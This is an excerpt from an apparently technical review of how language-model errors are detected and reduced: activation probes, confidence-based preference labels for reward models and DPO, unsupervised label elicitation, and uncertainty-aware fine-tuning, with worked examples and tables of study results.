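The paper also considers the rival explanation that correctness probes learn features specific to their own dataset. For instance, if a model does badly on sports questions in one dataset, a probe can improve its AUROC there by recognizing sports questions, but this doesn't help on a dataset about medicine.

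*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026), a study of financial questions, provides some evidence for this. A correctness probe trained on the activations of a randomly initialized network still reached an AUROC of 0.625, and it could only have been using surface features of the text. Wang's ordinary correctness probes also lost between 0.07 and 0.16 AUROC when he moved them from one set of financial questions to another. Both explanations may well be true, and neither implies that an entropy probe has learned to recognize truth. It may transfer better simply because uncertainty looks much the same across subjects.

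### What a "low entropy" label teaches

In the training data, confident errors get the same "low entropy" label as confident right answers. In the invented set of 1,000 answers, a probe that reproduced these labels perfectly would mark all 70 confident errors as safe.

Real probes do not reproduce their labels perfectly, and an imperfect probe can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Suppose the activations for those 1,000 answers come in two kinds, A and B, and the probe can only tell A from B.

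| | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 600 | 30 |
| Confident and wrong | 20 | 50 |
| Uncertain and right | 40 | 80 |
| Uncertain and wrong | 20 | 160 |

In kind A, 620 of 680 answers are labeled "low", and in kind B, 240 of 320 are labeled "high", so the probe learns to predict low entropy for A and high entropy for B. If a developer reads "low" as true and "high" as false, the probe is correct for 640 answers of kind A and 210 of kind B, or 85% of the total. Its training labels were correct for only 81%. The improvement comes from 50 confident errors whose activations resemble those of uncertain answers.

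If 45 of those 50 errors belong to kind A instead, most confident errors resemble confident right answers. The probe learns the same rule, but its accuracy falls to 80.5%, and it catches 5 of the 70 confident errors. So the outcome depends on which answers the confident errors resemble inside the model, and the labels do not affect that outcome.

*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features of which few are active at once. It found some features tied only to uncertainty, some only to incorrectness, and some to both. Training on entropy labels rewards a probe for using the uncertainty features and the mixed ones, but does little to reward using the incorrectness-only features, which are the most likely to expose a confident error.

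Few studies have directly tested whether entropy probes outperform their labels. In all twelve combinations of model and question set that Phillips and colleagues tested, the probe had a lower AUROC than the sampled entropy. But the probe was trained on binary labels, which are cruder than the entropies they were derived from, so this comparison doesn't quite answer the question. However, when they used the scores to decide which of Gemma's trivia answers to withhold, the entropy probe came closer to the ideal order than the sampled entropy did, though the difference was barely larger than its margin of error.

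No study appears to have tested entropy probes on confident errors alone. Phillips and colleagues came close with a plot of Qwen3-4B's trivia answers, but it did not include the entropy probe. Many of the answers had an entropy of zero, some right and some wrong. The correctness probe gave these answers a range of risk scores, often with higher scores for the wrong ones.

Answers tied at zero also limit how far a developer can lower the error rate. If 500 answers have an entropy of zero and 90 of them are wrong, no entropy cutoff can bring the error rate below 18%, except by choosing among the tied answers at random. Phillips and colleagues observed such a limit with Ministral 8B on BioASQ, where entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate down to 15% without withholding most answers. Adding the correctness probe lowered the limit.

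They conclude that combining the correctness probe with an entropy measure generally helps, but their figures support this better for the entropy probe than for sampled entropy. Adding the correctness probe to the entropy probe raised the average AUROC on trivia from 0.745 to about 0.82. Adding it to sampled entropy slightly lowered the average on both medical sets.

### Activations that track recall more than truth

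Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give reasons to expect the worse of the two invented cases, in which confident errors look like confident right answers. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is".

They divided the completions into correct answers, associated errors and unassociated errors. In an associated error, the model relies on something it learned about the person. For example, it may write "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" because it strongly links Obama with Chicago and wrongly uses that link to complete a sentence about his birthplace. An unassociated error is closer to a guess, such as naming Portland as the birthplace of someone who rarely appears in the model's training data.

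To tell the two apart, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the person's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities shifted. Attention is the mechanism that carries information from one token to another. They classified an error as associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. In Llama, this gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

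Associated errors looked much like correct answers inside the model. The activations for the name had about the same magnitude in both, but were up to 5% smaller for unassociated errors in the middle layers. Disrupting the activations for the name or for the last token also affected correct answers and associated errors in similar ways. These checks matter because the attention results alone would be circular, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge. In a plot of the last token's activations, the unassociated errors formed their own cluster, while the associated errors lay among the correct answers. The model's probabilities were also concentrated on few answers for both associated errors and correct answers, so a label based on entropy would tend to put them in the same class.

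The effect on detection was large, even for probes trained on correctness labels. The figures below are AUROCs for separating each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | Unassociated errors, Llama | Associated errors, Llama | Unassociated errors, Mistral | Associated errors, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
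| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Some of the drop follows from how Cheang and colleagues chose the errors, since associated errors had to resemble correct answers in their reliance on the name. But the probes could use any other feature of the activations and still reached only 0.69. That is above chance, so the activations carry some information about truth, but they carry much more about whether the model is recalling something.

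Associated errors were also more common for famous subjects. For the least-viewed people on Wikipedia, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most-viewed people, 14% of answers were associated errors, which made up nearly three in ten mistakes. People probably ask more often about famous subjects, so associated errors may be a larger share of mistakes in everyday use than in the full set of questions.

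### Refusal that does not carry over

Cheang and colleagues then trained one version of Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, and another to decline 1,000 that had produced associated errors. They also trained each version to keep Llama's original answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. They tested both versions on 200 new questions of each kind.

The version trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of new questions with unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of questions with associated errors and 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. With 200 questions in each group, those rates differ by three refusals, so the training did not teach the model to tell associated errors from correct answers. The version trained on associated errors did poorly even on errors of that type, refusing 33% of new questions with associated errors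 and 23.5% of those with unassociated errors.

If the first version's refusal rates held for all 12,293 sentences, the answers it still gave would be right 51% of the time, compared with 29% before training. But associated errors, which uncertainty doesn't reveal, would rise from 16% of its mistakes to 43%.

The labels in this experiment were based on reference answers, so mislabeling did not cause the poor transfer. Labels based on confidence would add mislabeling, because they would mark many of the associated errors as questions the model should answer. The experiment used one round of fine-tuning on four kinds of fact, and a larger or more varied training set might work better.

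*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found a similar pattern without training. Shifting the activations of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models made them abstain on uncertain errors more readily than on confident ones, at every strength tested. Even shifts in random directions had this effect, which suggests that uncertain answers are easier to disturb. The models started abstaining on confident errors only at strengths that also made them abstain on correct answers. At one setting, Llama's abstentions rose by 40 percentage points on confident errors and by 33 on correct answers.

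### A usable signal in financial calculations

Wang found more encouraging results on questions that require calculation. The model has to find one to three figures in an excerpt from a company's filings, which includes a table, and compute something from them, such as a percentage change. It reasons in writing before giving a number. Wang counted an answer as confident if eight further samples at temperature 0.7 all agreed with it.

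On FinQA, a set of about 6,100 such questions, confident errors made up 19% of all answers from Qwen3-8B, 14% from Gemma-2-9B and 5% from Llama-3.1-8B. Wang trained probes on correctness labels and compared them with the best of four signals from the model's output (three measures of token probability, plus P(True)). The table gives AUROC among confident answers only.

| Model | Best output signal | Probe before the answer | Probe over the whole answer |
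|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The 0.625 that Wang obtained from the untrained network is a fairer baseline than 0.5, although he measured it on all answers and not just the confident ones. The probes beat it by a modest margin for Llama and a larger one for the other two models. On TAT-QA, the other set of financial questions, each model made only 44 to 74 confident errors, too few to establish an advantage.

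The probes were most useful for calculation mistakes, in which the model used the right figures but got the wrong result, and for answers with the wrong sign. On these errors they scored between 0.70 and 0.81, while a classifier combining all four output signals scored between 0.47 and 0.61. If reviewers could check only 20% of Qwen's answers, they would catch 40% of its confident errors by using the probe's score to choose which answers to check, compared with 23% using P(True).

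Wang's results are closer to those of Cheang and colleagues than the papers' titles and conclusions suggest. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors in Llama 3 8B and 0.70 on confident errors in Llama 3.1 8B. Cheang and colleagues consider such a score far too low for reliable detection, but Wang only needs a ranking that helps reviewers decide what to check first.

Differences between the tasks could explain the higher scores for Qwen and Gemma. Cheang and colleagues' sentences test stored facts, and nothing in the prompt contradicts a false answer. Wang's prompts contain the figures needed to answer, so a calculation mistake conflicts with information the model has just processed. His main probe also averages activations over the entire written solution. Finally, Wang selected errors by agreement among samples, while Cheang and colleagues selected them by reliance on the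 subject.

Both studies trained their probes on correctness labels, and so did Tan and colleagues for the probes that still worked on self-consistent errors. These results don't show that an entropy probe would find the same signal.

### Labels and test sets in detector comparisons

Probes in general had mixed results in a broader comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets ranging from trivia to code and tool use. On question answering, a correctness probe called SAPLMA had average AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.81 across four models, while semantic entropy from five samples had 0.59 to 0.66. But with Llama-3.2-3B, detectors that used token probabilities did slightly better on average than those that used activations.

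*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result to Wang's. Roy and colleagues tested seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. In every model with more than 410 million parameters, confidence measured from the output detected errors better than activation probes did, by as much as 0.157. The probes' remaining advantage was that they could flag a question before the model wrote anything. The study measured detection of errors in general, so probes could still do better than output confidence on confident errors.

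TruthfulQA seems to be a direct test, since it focuses on misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for correctness probes. Wrong answers averaged only slightly higher entropy than right ones (0.115 versus 0.060). *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.925 for correctness probes on the same questions.

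These high scores probably overstate how well probes detect misconceptions. Namjoo and colleagues showed that a classifier can often pick the true answer on TruthfulQA from its negations and hedges. Some evaluations also use one right and one wrong reference answer per question. Semantic entropy is computed from the model's samples, which depend only on the question, so it gives both answers the same score and cannot do better than chance.

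OpenHalDet includes a detector called "Semantic Entropy Probe", but Li and colleagues trained it to predict whether answers were correct, not their semantic entropy. GPT-4o-mini assigned the correctness labels with access to the reference answers. The detector's average AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.81 on question answering therefore provide no evidence about probes trained on entropy.

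## Reward models built from a model's own confidence

A reward model trained on pairs that the developer labeled by confidence passes its errors on to another model, because its scores decide which answers that model learns to give. A probe that learns wrong labels gives bad warnings but doesn't change the model it monitors.

### From pairs to a reward

Write r(A) for the reward that a reward model gives to answer A. A pair shows only which answer won, so training needs a rule that links two rewards to a winner. The usual rule comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

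P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Training minimizes the average of −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs, where σ converts the difference between two answers' rewards into a probability of winning. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of about 2.2 gives the higher-reward answer a 90% chance. If one kind of answer wins 90% of its pairs against another, the loss is smallest at a lead of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If it wins every pair, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so training keeps widening the lead.

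Reinforcement learning then uses the reward to change a second model. To stop that model from drifting too far, most developers subtract a penalty and maximize the average of

r(A) − β ln(π(A) / π₀(A))

where π₀(A) is the probability of answer A before training, π(A) is its probability now, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective satisfies

π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

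With β = 1 and a lead of 2.2, an answer that began at even odds with its rival becomes nine times as likely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It solves the last equation for r(A) − r(B) and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss for a pair in which A won is then

−ln σ(β ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β ln(π(B) / π₀(B)))

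The training objective contains only probabilities that the model itself computes. There is no separate reward model, so a pair in which the wrong answer is labeled the winner trains the model directly toward that answer.

### Confidence as a substitute for fact-checking

Fact-checking by hand is too slow to supply many pairs. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite an estimate of about nine minutes for a professional to check one short biography. They built their pairs automatically, using biographies of well-known people and answers to questions about medical conditions. Their confidence-based method has five steps:

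1. Sample several answers to each prompt at temperature 1.
2. Have GPT-3.5 split each answer into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello".
3. Have GPT-3.5 turn each claim into a question that allows only one kind of answer. "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" works, whereas "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could also be about basketball.
4. Put each question to the base model Llama 1 twenty times and group the matching replies. The claim's score is the share of replies in the largest group.
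5. Average the scores of an answer's claims. In every pair of answers to a prompt, the one with the higher average wins, and ties drop out.

An answer whose claims score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.65 averages 0.80, so it ranks above one whose claims score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.35, which averages 0.70. Ten biographies of one person make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set provide up to 13,320 pairs. Tian and colleagues then trained on the pairs with DPO.

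For comparison, they built a second set of pairs with FactScore, a program that measures what share of an answer's claims Wikipedia supports. The table compares both with ordinary fine-tuning on sampled answers. The counts are claims per biography.

| Model and training | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Accuracy, biographies | Accuracy, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, fine-tuning only | 13.8 | 12.2 | 56.8% | 63.0% |
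| Llama 1, confidence pairs | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 1, Wikipedia pairs | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81.2% | 70.7% |
| Llama 2, fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| Llama 2, confidence pairs | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama 2, Wikipedia pairs | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 78.3% |

On biographies, using the model's confidence gave most of the improvement that using Wikipedia did. Part of that improvement came from making fewer claims, since the number of correct claims also fell. The medical gains were smaller, and Llama 1's answers contained more wrong claims after training on confidence pairs (6.9 instead of 6.3). This may be because errors in biographies are often dates and places that vary between samples, while medical errors include misconceptions that recur. Tian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

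The paper's headline result comes from the model trained on the Wikipedia pairs, which had an error rate 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions than Llama 2's chat version. The same calculation for the model trained on the confidence pairs gives reductions of 39% and 19%. FactScore also graded the final answers, which may favor the Wikipedia model because it was trained on FactScore's judgments. Human raters confirmed the Wikipedia model's gains, but they did not rate the confidence-based model.

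### A pair with the wrong winner

Suppose a model writes two answers about cracking your knuckles, each with four claims. Three of the claims are the same in both answers, and each has a score of 0.8. The fourth is a warning about arthritis in answer A and a statement that there is no known harm in answer B. When the model is asked about the effects 20 times, it names arthritis 18 times and no harm twice.

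Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, build pairs from how far individual facts agree across sampled answers. If a claim's score is the share of samples that agree with it, the arthritis claim scores 0.9 and the true claim 0.1:

- answer A: (0.9 + 3 × 0.8) / 4 = 0.825
- answer B: (0.1 + 3 × 0.8) / 4 = 0.625

Answer A wins, so the pair is reversed. Tian and colleagues' rule gives a different result because it uses the size of the largest group, whether or not the claim belongs to that group. Both claims lead to the same question, so both score 0.9 and the tied pair is discarded. But the myth still raises the score of any answer that contains it. If B instead made a true claim that scored 0.5 because the model was less sure of it, B would average 0.725 and lose to A.

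A single reversed pair has little effect. To see the effect of many, suppose a training set has 1,000 pairs, each with one true and one false claim. The familiar claim is true in 850 pairs and false in the other 150. The table shows how many labels each of two simple rules would fit.

| Source of the labels | Rule: the true claim wins | Rule: the familiar claim wins |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 1,000 | 850 |
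| Reference answers, with 15% flipped at random | 850 | 745 |
| Agreement among samples | 850 | 1,000 |

The last two sets of labels have the same error rate. When the errors are random, truth still predicts the labels better than familiarity does, as the label-noise formula implies, but when the errors come from agreement, familiarity predicts the labels perfectly. A reward model that can recognize familiar claims then lowers its loss by scoring them higher, even when they are false, and it can apply this preference to prompts outside the training set.

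Training on that reward also makes the model more likely to repeat the myth. The knuckle model began with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of arthritis. If the myth's reward is 2.2 higher than the correct answer's and β is 1, the odds become 81 to 1, and the myth's probability rises from 90% to almost 99%. Samples would then disagree less often, making the myth even harder to detect from disagreement.

### Later factuality training

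Chen and colleagues report that their method beat a strong supervised baseline by 1.95 points on average, across two models and two sets of long-form questions. One set consists of biographies, a task on which Tian and colleagues' confidence pairs also did well. An average over such questions cannot show how the method affects myths.

*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) trains an explicit reward model. The method generates several reasoned answers per prompt, ranks them by the model's confidence, fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to the ranking and uses it for reinforcement learning. A variant skips the reward model and applies DPO to the ranking directly.

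Other methods also use outside checks. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) scores a solution by the mean probability of the tokens in its final answer, but its DPO version builds pairs from both confidence and correctness. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids looking up documents during training by preparing a checklist of facts and a truthfulness reward model in advance. Its reward favors knowledge that the base model produces and that has also been verified. Verification matters most for myths, which a model can repeat very consistently.

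Accurate preference pairs do not guarantee that factuality training will carry over to other tasks. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and four related algorithms on two Llama chat models. They trained each model on about 2,700 pairs of biographies, using FactScore to pick the better one in each pair. Most of the algorithms improved the biographies, but performance on other kinds of questions rose only slightly or fell, by up to 8.47%.

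The models' choice of words also changed much less on unfamiliar tasks. About three times as many tokens shifted on biographies as on general open-ended questions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models had learned too little from the pairs, not that they had learned misleading features. The researchers added pairs about single facts, in which the model judges a claim true or false and the correct judgment is preferred. They used only claims that the model judged correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others, which leaves out any myth that the model judges true every time. Performance rose by 3.45% on average across familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

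### Labels that predict one another

Agreement among samples treats each question separately. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead choose a label by how well it fits the labels of all the other examples. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), marks claims true or false without reference answers and then trains the model on those labels. It gives a labeled set D the score

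U(D) = α × Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled examples) − I(D)

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labeled true. To compute the probability, ICM shows the model the other claims with their labels and asks it for this one. The weight α usually starts at 50.

Suppose three arithmetic claims are all labeled correctly, and the model predicts each label with probability 0.9. The sum of the log probabilities is 3 × ln 0.9, or −0.32. If one label is wrong, it is hard to predict and makes the other two harder to predict as well. If the probabilities are then 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, the sum falls to −2.63. Marking every claim "true" can also make the labels very predictable, so the score subtracts contradictions.

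A set of n claims has 2ⁿ possible labelings, too many to try, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways of relabeling the two examples and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks.

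The search accepts a change that lowers U by 5 with probability 61% early on, and about 2% by the thousandth step. Accepting some such changes at the start helps the search escape a poor initial set of labels, and later steps can revisit old labels. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on the finished labels, using the 8-billion-parameter version for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other two tasks in the table.

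| Task | Reference or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Judging answers on TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

A model that repeats a myth when asked a question may still classify the myth correctly after seeing many claims sorted into true and false. This may explain the TruthfulQA result, which seems to contradict the knuckle example because these labels also come from the model alone. ICM also benefits from clues in TruthfulQA's wording that a real collection of myths might not contain. Namjoo and colleagues showed that negations and hedges often give away the correct answers, so labels that follow the style of a typical debunking would be easy to predict from one another and mostly right.

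Wen and colleagues also tested whether the models could simply tolerate wrong labels. They took correct labels, flipped enough at random to match ICM's accuracy, and used them as examples in a prompt. The models did substantially worse than with ICM's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of the task, so ICM's mistakes disturb that understanding less than random ones do. This match helps average accuracy, but the labels can't correct the model's understanding where it is wrong.

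### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to build a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet, an assistant from Anthropic, where most of them worked. They labeled 5,000 pairs of replies by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The replies were too long and numerous to fit into one prompt, so they split the pairs into groups and labeled each group with a model trained on the others. They then trained two assistants with reinforcement learning, one using this reward model and the other using a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels.

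A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus graded both assistants. The assistant trained without human labels matched the other on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues also tested the reward models directly, and training on 5,000 human labels produced a better reward model on average than training on 5,000 ICM labels. On two of the hardest test sets, most reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

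ICM can only find distinctions that already stand out to the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues made up a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then used ICM to label the better poem in each pair. The labels matched the reader's preferences no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. This failure is easy to foresee, but a failure would be harder to notice if some other distinction, such as what most people believe, stood out to the model more than truth did.

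### Tests on less convenient data

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built data sets with such competing distinctions. They argue that the usual tests are too easy because truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. Instead of ICM, they used bootstrapped prompting, which takes less compute. In this method, a model labels examples, sees its labels in the next prompt and labels again. Earlier work had found that its labels were similar in accuracy to ICM's. They also tested several kinds of probes that learn without labels.

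To test prominent features, Canavan and colleagues added a professor's opinion to mathematics problems. The professor endorsed one of two solutions at random, so the opinion carried no information about the correct answer. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. They suggest that the professor had more effect because agreement with a person stands out more to a model than punctuation or tense.

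Another test used statements by politicians and other public figures, each with a factual rating and a political leaning. Even with a prompt about factual correctness, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. A developer without reference answers would see confident, orderly labels and no sign of this problem.

Compared with training on balanced data, two kinds of unsupervised probe did about as well or better when every mathematical solution in the training set was wrong, but significantly worse when every solution was right. Detecting malicious computer commands was harder, and no unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. A probe trained on labeled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter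 one.

The last challenge mixed mathematics with political value judgments that have no correct answer. A good method should give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores on mathematics and X is an equal mixture of both sets. If each set has a variance of 4 and the same mean, the result is 2/4, or 50%. If the variance on politics is only 0.5, it is 2/2.25, or 89%. Every method without labels for the task itself scored below 60%, although some separated right from wrong mathematics with an AUROC above 0.8. Labels from these methods would present political opinions as facts with much the same confidence as solutions to sums.

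Ensembling recovered part of the lost performance. Canavan and colleagues combined the scores of up to 256 probes, hoping that some would track truth even if the most prominent feature was something else. They weighted each probe either by its agreement with the rest or by its performance on the easy number task. On the political statements, only ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the activations produced labels that followed correctness more closely than political leaning. No ensemble worked reliably on all the challenges, nor did combining unsupervised training with easy labeled examples.

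### Reward models that favor confident wording

Human preference data can also produce a reward model that favors confidence, in this case confident wording. A model can state a guess flatly or hedge an answer it gets right in every sample, so a developer who replaced self-derived labels with human preferences could introduce a different bias.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated this bias by having reward models score two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 added and the other with one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when annotators had rejected the answer. A model trained with DPO, which acts as its own reward model, showed the same bias. Reinforcement learning with such reward models therefore encourages higher stated confidence regardless of accuracy,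 which helps explain why post-trained models so often report confidence near the maximum.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested confidence expressed in words instead of numbers. They gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, followed by answer openings such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, openings that stressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedges scored −1.86. Plain wording scored higher than emphatic wording, so the model did not reward certainty as such. Leng and colleagues compared only high with low confidence, so the two results are compatible if the main effect is a penalty for expressing doubt.

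Zhou and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in the human judgments behind that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model's scores give a plain opening a more than 99% chance of beating a hedged one, whereas annotators chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The openings contained no answer, so the reward model had little else to score, but a small preference in the data can evidently become a large difference in reward.

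Both biases can count against the same answer. In the knuckle example, the careful reply "There is no good evidence of harm" would lose if answers were ranked by agreement, because it is rare. It could also lose if they were ranked by human preferences, because it sounds less definite than a warning about arthritis.

### Corrections to the reward

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections that need no new reference answers. One trains the reward model further on the doctored copies, so that it scores the high-confidence copy higher if annotators chose the answer and the low-confidence copy higher if they rejected it. They also add these comparisons to DPO.

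The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores:

new reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer with its stated confidence removed, s is that confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average is a running average of recent scores. If the average is 0, an answer with r = 1 gets 1.8 at 90% stated confidence and 0.4 at 20%. An answer with r = −1 gets −1.8 and −0.4 at the same two levels, so it does better with lower stated confidence.

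Both corrections generally reduced calibration error without much loss of accuracy. For Llama 3 8B on a test of common sense, adjusting the scores lowered ECE from 0.173 after ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.046. The AUROC was 0.58 in both cases, so the model's stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy but still barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The adjustment also treats an above-average reward as a sign of a good answer. If the reward model scores familiar myths highly, the formula gives a higher reward for stating them with confidence.

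Another option is to swap the labels on some pairs. Zhou and colleagues mention this as a way to counter the bias against hedging, but warn that it could introduce new biases. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) swap labels only when outside information shows that the winner is less factual than the loser. Their method, F-DPO, labels each answer h = 0 if it is factual and h = 1 if it contains a false or unsupported claim. It swaps the winner and loser when the winner has h = 1 and the loser has h = 0. In the knuckle pair, the true answer would become the winner.

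F-DPO also puts more weight on pairs that differ in factuality. Let m be the DPO difference before multiplying by β:

m = ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − ln(π(B) / π₀(B))

For a pair with a factual winner and a false loser, F-DPO replaces m with m − λ and sets λ to 100. With β = 0.1, a common choice, the strength of each ordinary DPO update is below 1% of its maximum once m reaches 50, so the model has nearly stopped learning from that pair. The strength of an F-DPO update is still above 99% of its maximum at that point.

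The outside labels came from GPT-4o-mini, which judged answers from a public preference collection. Chaduvula and colleagues also had a language model write false versions of correct answers, for a total of 45,000 pairs. They then trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the share of answers with serious factual problems for four of them.

| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
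|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO increased the error rate in five of the seven models, as one would expect if the preference labels often favored fluent but false answers. F-DPO beat standard DPO in all seven, though the smallest Gemma model still did worse than before training. Label swapping accounted for only part of the improvement. In Qwen3-8B, adding only the swaps to standard DPO lowered the error rate from 30.2% to 28.0%, while adding only the extra weight lowered it to 15.0%.

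On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 47.2% after standard DPO and rose to 58.5% after F-DPO. This result is useful because GPT-4o-mini, which labeled the training pairs and graded the answers behind the table, did not grade this test. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated well with human ratings in a sample (r = 0.8). But it is itself a language model, and if it labels a myth as factual, F-DPO will not correct a pair in which the myth is the preferred answer. Checking a sample of its labels against reliable sources, especially on subjects where misconceptions are common, would show how often that happens.

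## Training a model to refuse or hedge when it is uncertain

A developer can also train a model to decline some questions, or to say how sure it is of each answer, instead of choosing between its answers. If the developer uses the model's uncertainty to decide which questions it should decline or hedge on, the model may learn to withhold or hedge true answers that it gives inconsistently. In the invented set of 1,000 answers, 120 were true but given inconsistently.

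*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) argues that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to guess, because every training question comes with an answer, even when the model doesn't know it. The method has the model answer each training question once and compares its answer with the reference. It then adds "I am sure" to the end of the training example if the two match, and "I am unsure" if they don't.

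The example always gives the reference answer, so "I am unsure" follows a true statement, and the doubt is only about whether the model could have produced that answer itself.

An unsupervised version, R-Tuning-U, uses the model's uncertainty to decide which ending to add to each training example. The model answers each question ten times at temperature 0.7, and the entropy of its answers measures its uncertainty. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure", and the rest get "I am sure". This sorting needs no reference answers, although the training examples still contain them.

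Zhang and colleagues compared the methods by average precision. To calculate it, they ranked a model's answers from most to least confident. For each right answer, they found the share of answers that were right up to and including that one, then averaged those shares. If the ranking runs right, right, wrong, right, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.92. Unlike AUROC, average precision also rises when the model simply gets more questions right.

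The table shows average results for three early Llama-type models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. ParaRel contains questions about simple facts, such as a person's citizenship. The last column shows results for a model with ordinary fine-tuning, which answers each test question ten times and uses the share of matching answers as its confidence.

| Test questions | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | Agreement at test time |
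|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, subjects seen in training | 93.8 | 94.4 | 88.6 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 73.8 | 76.4 | 68.9 |
| MMLU, subjects seen in training | 51.0 | 51.8 | 43.8 |
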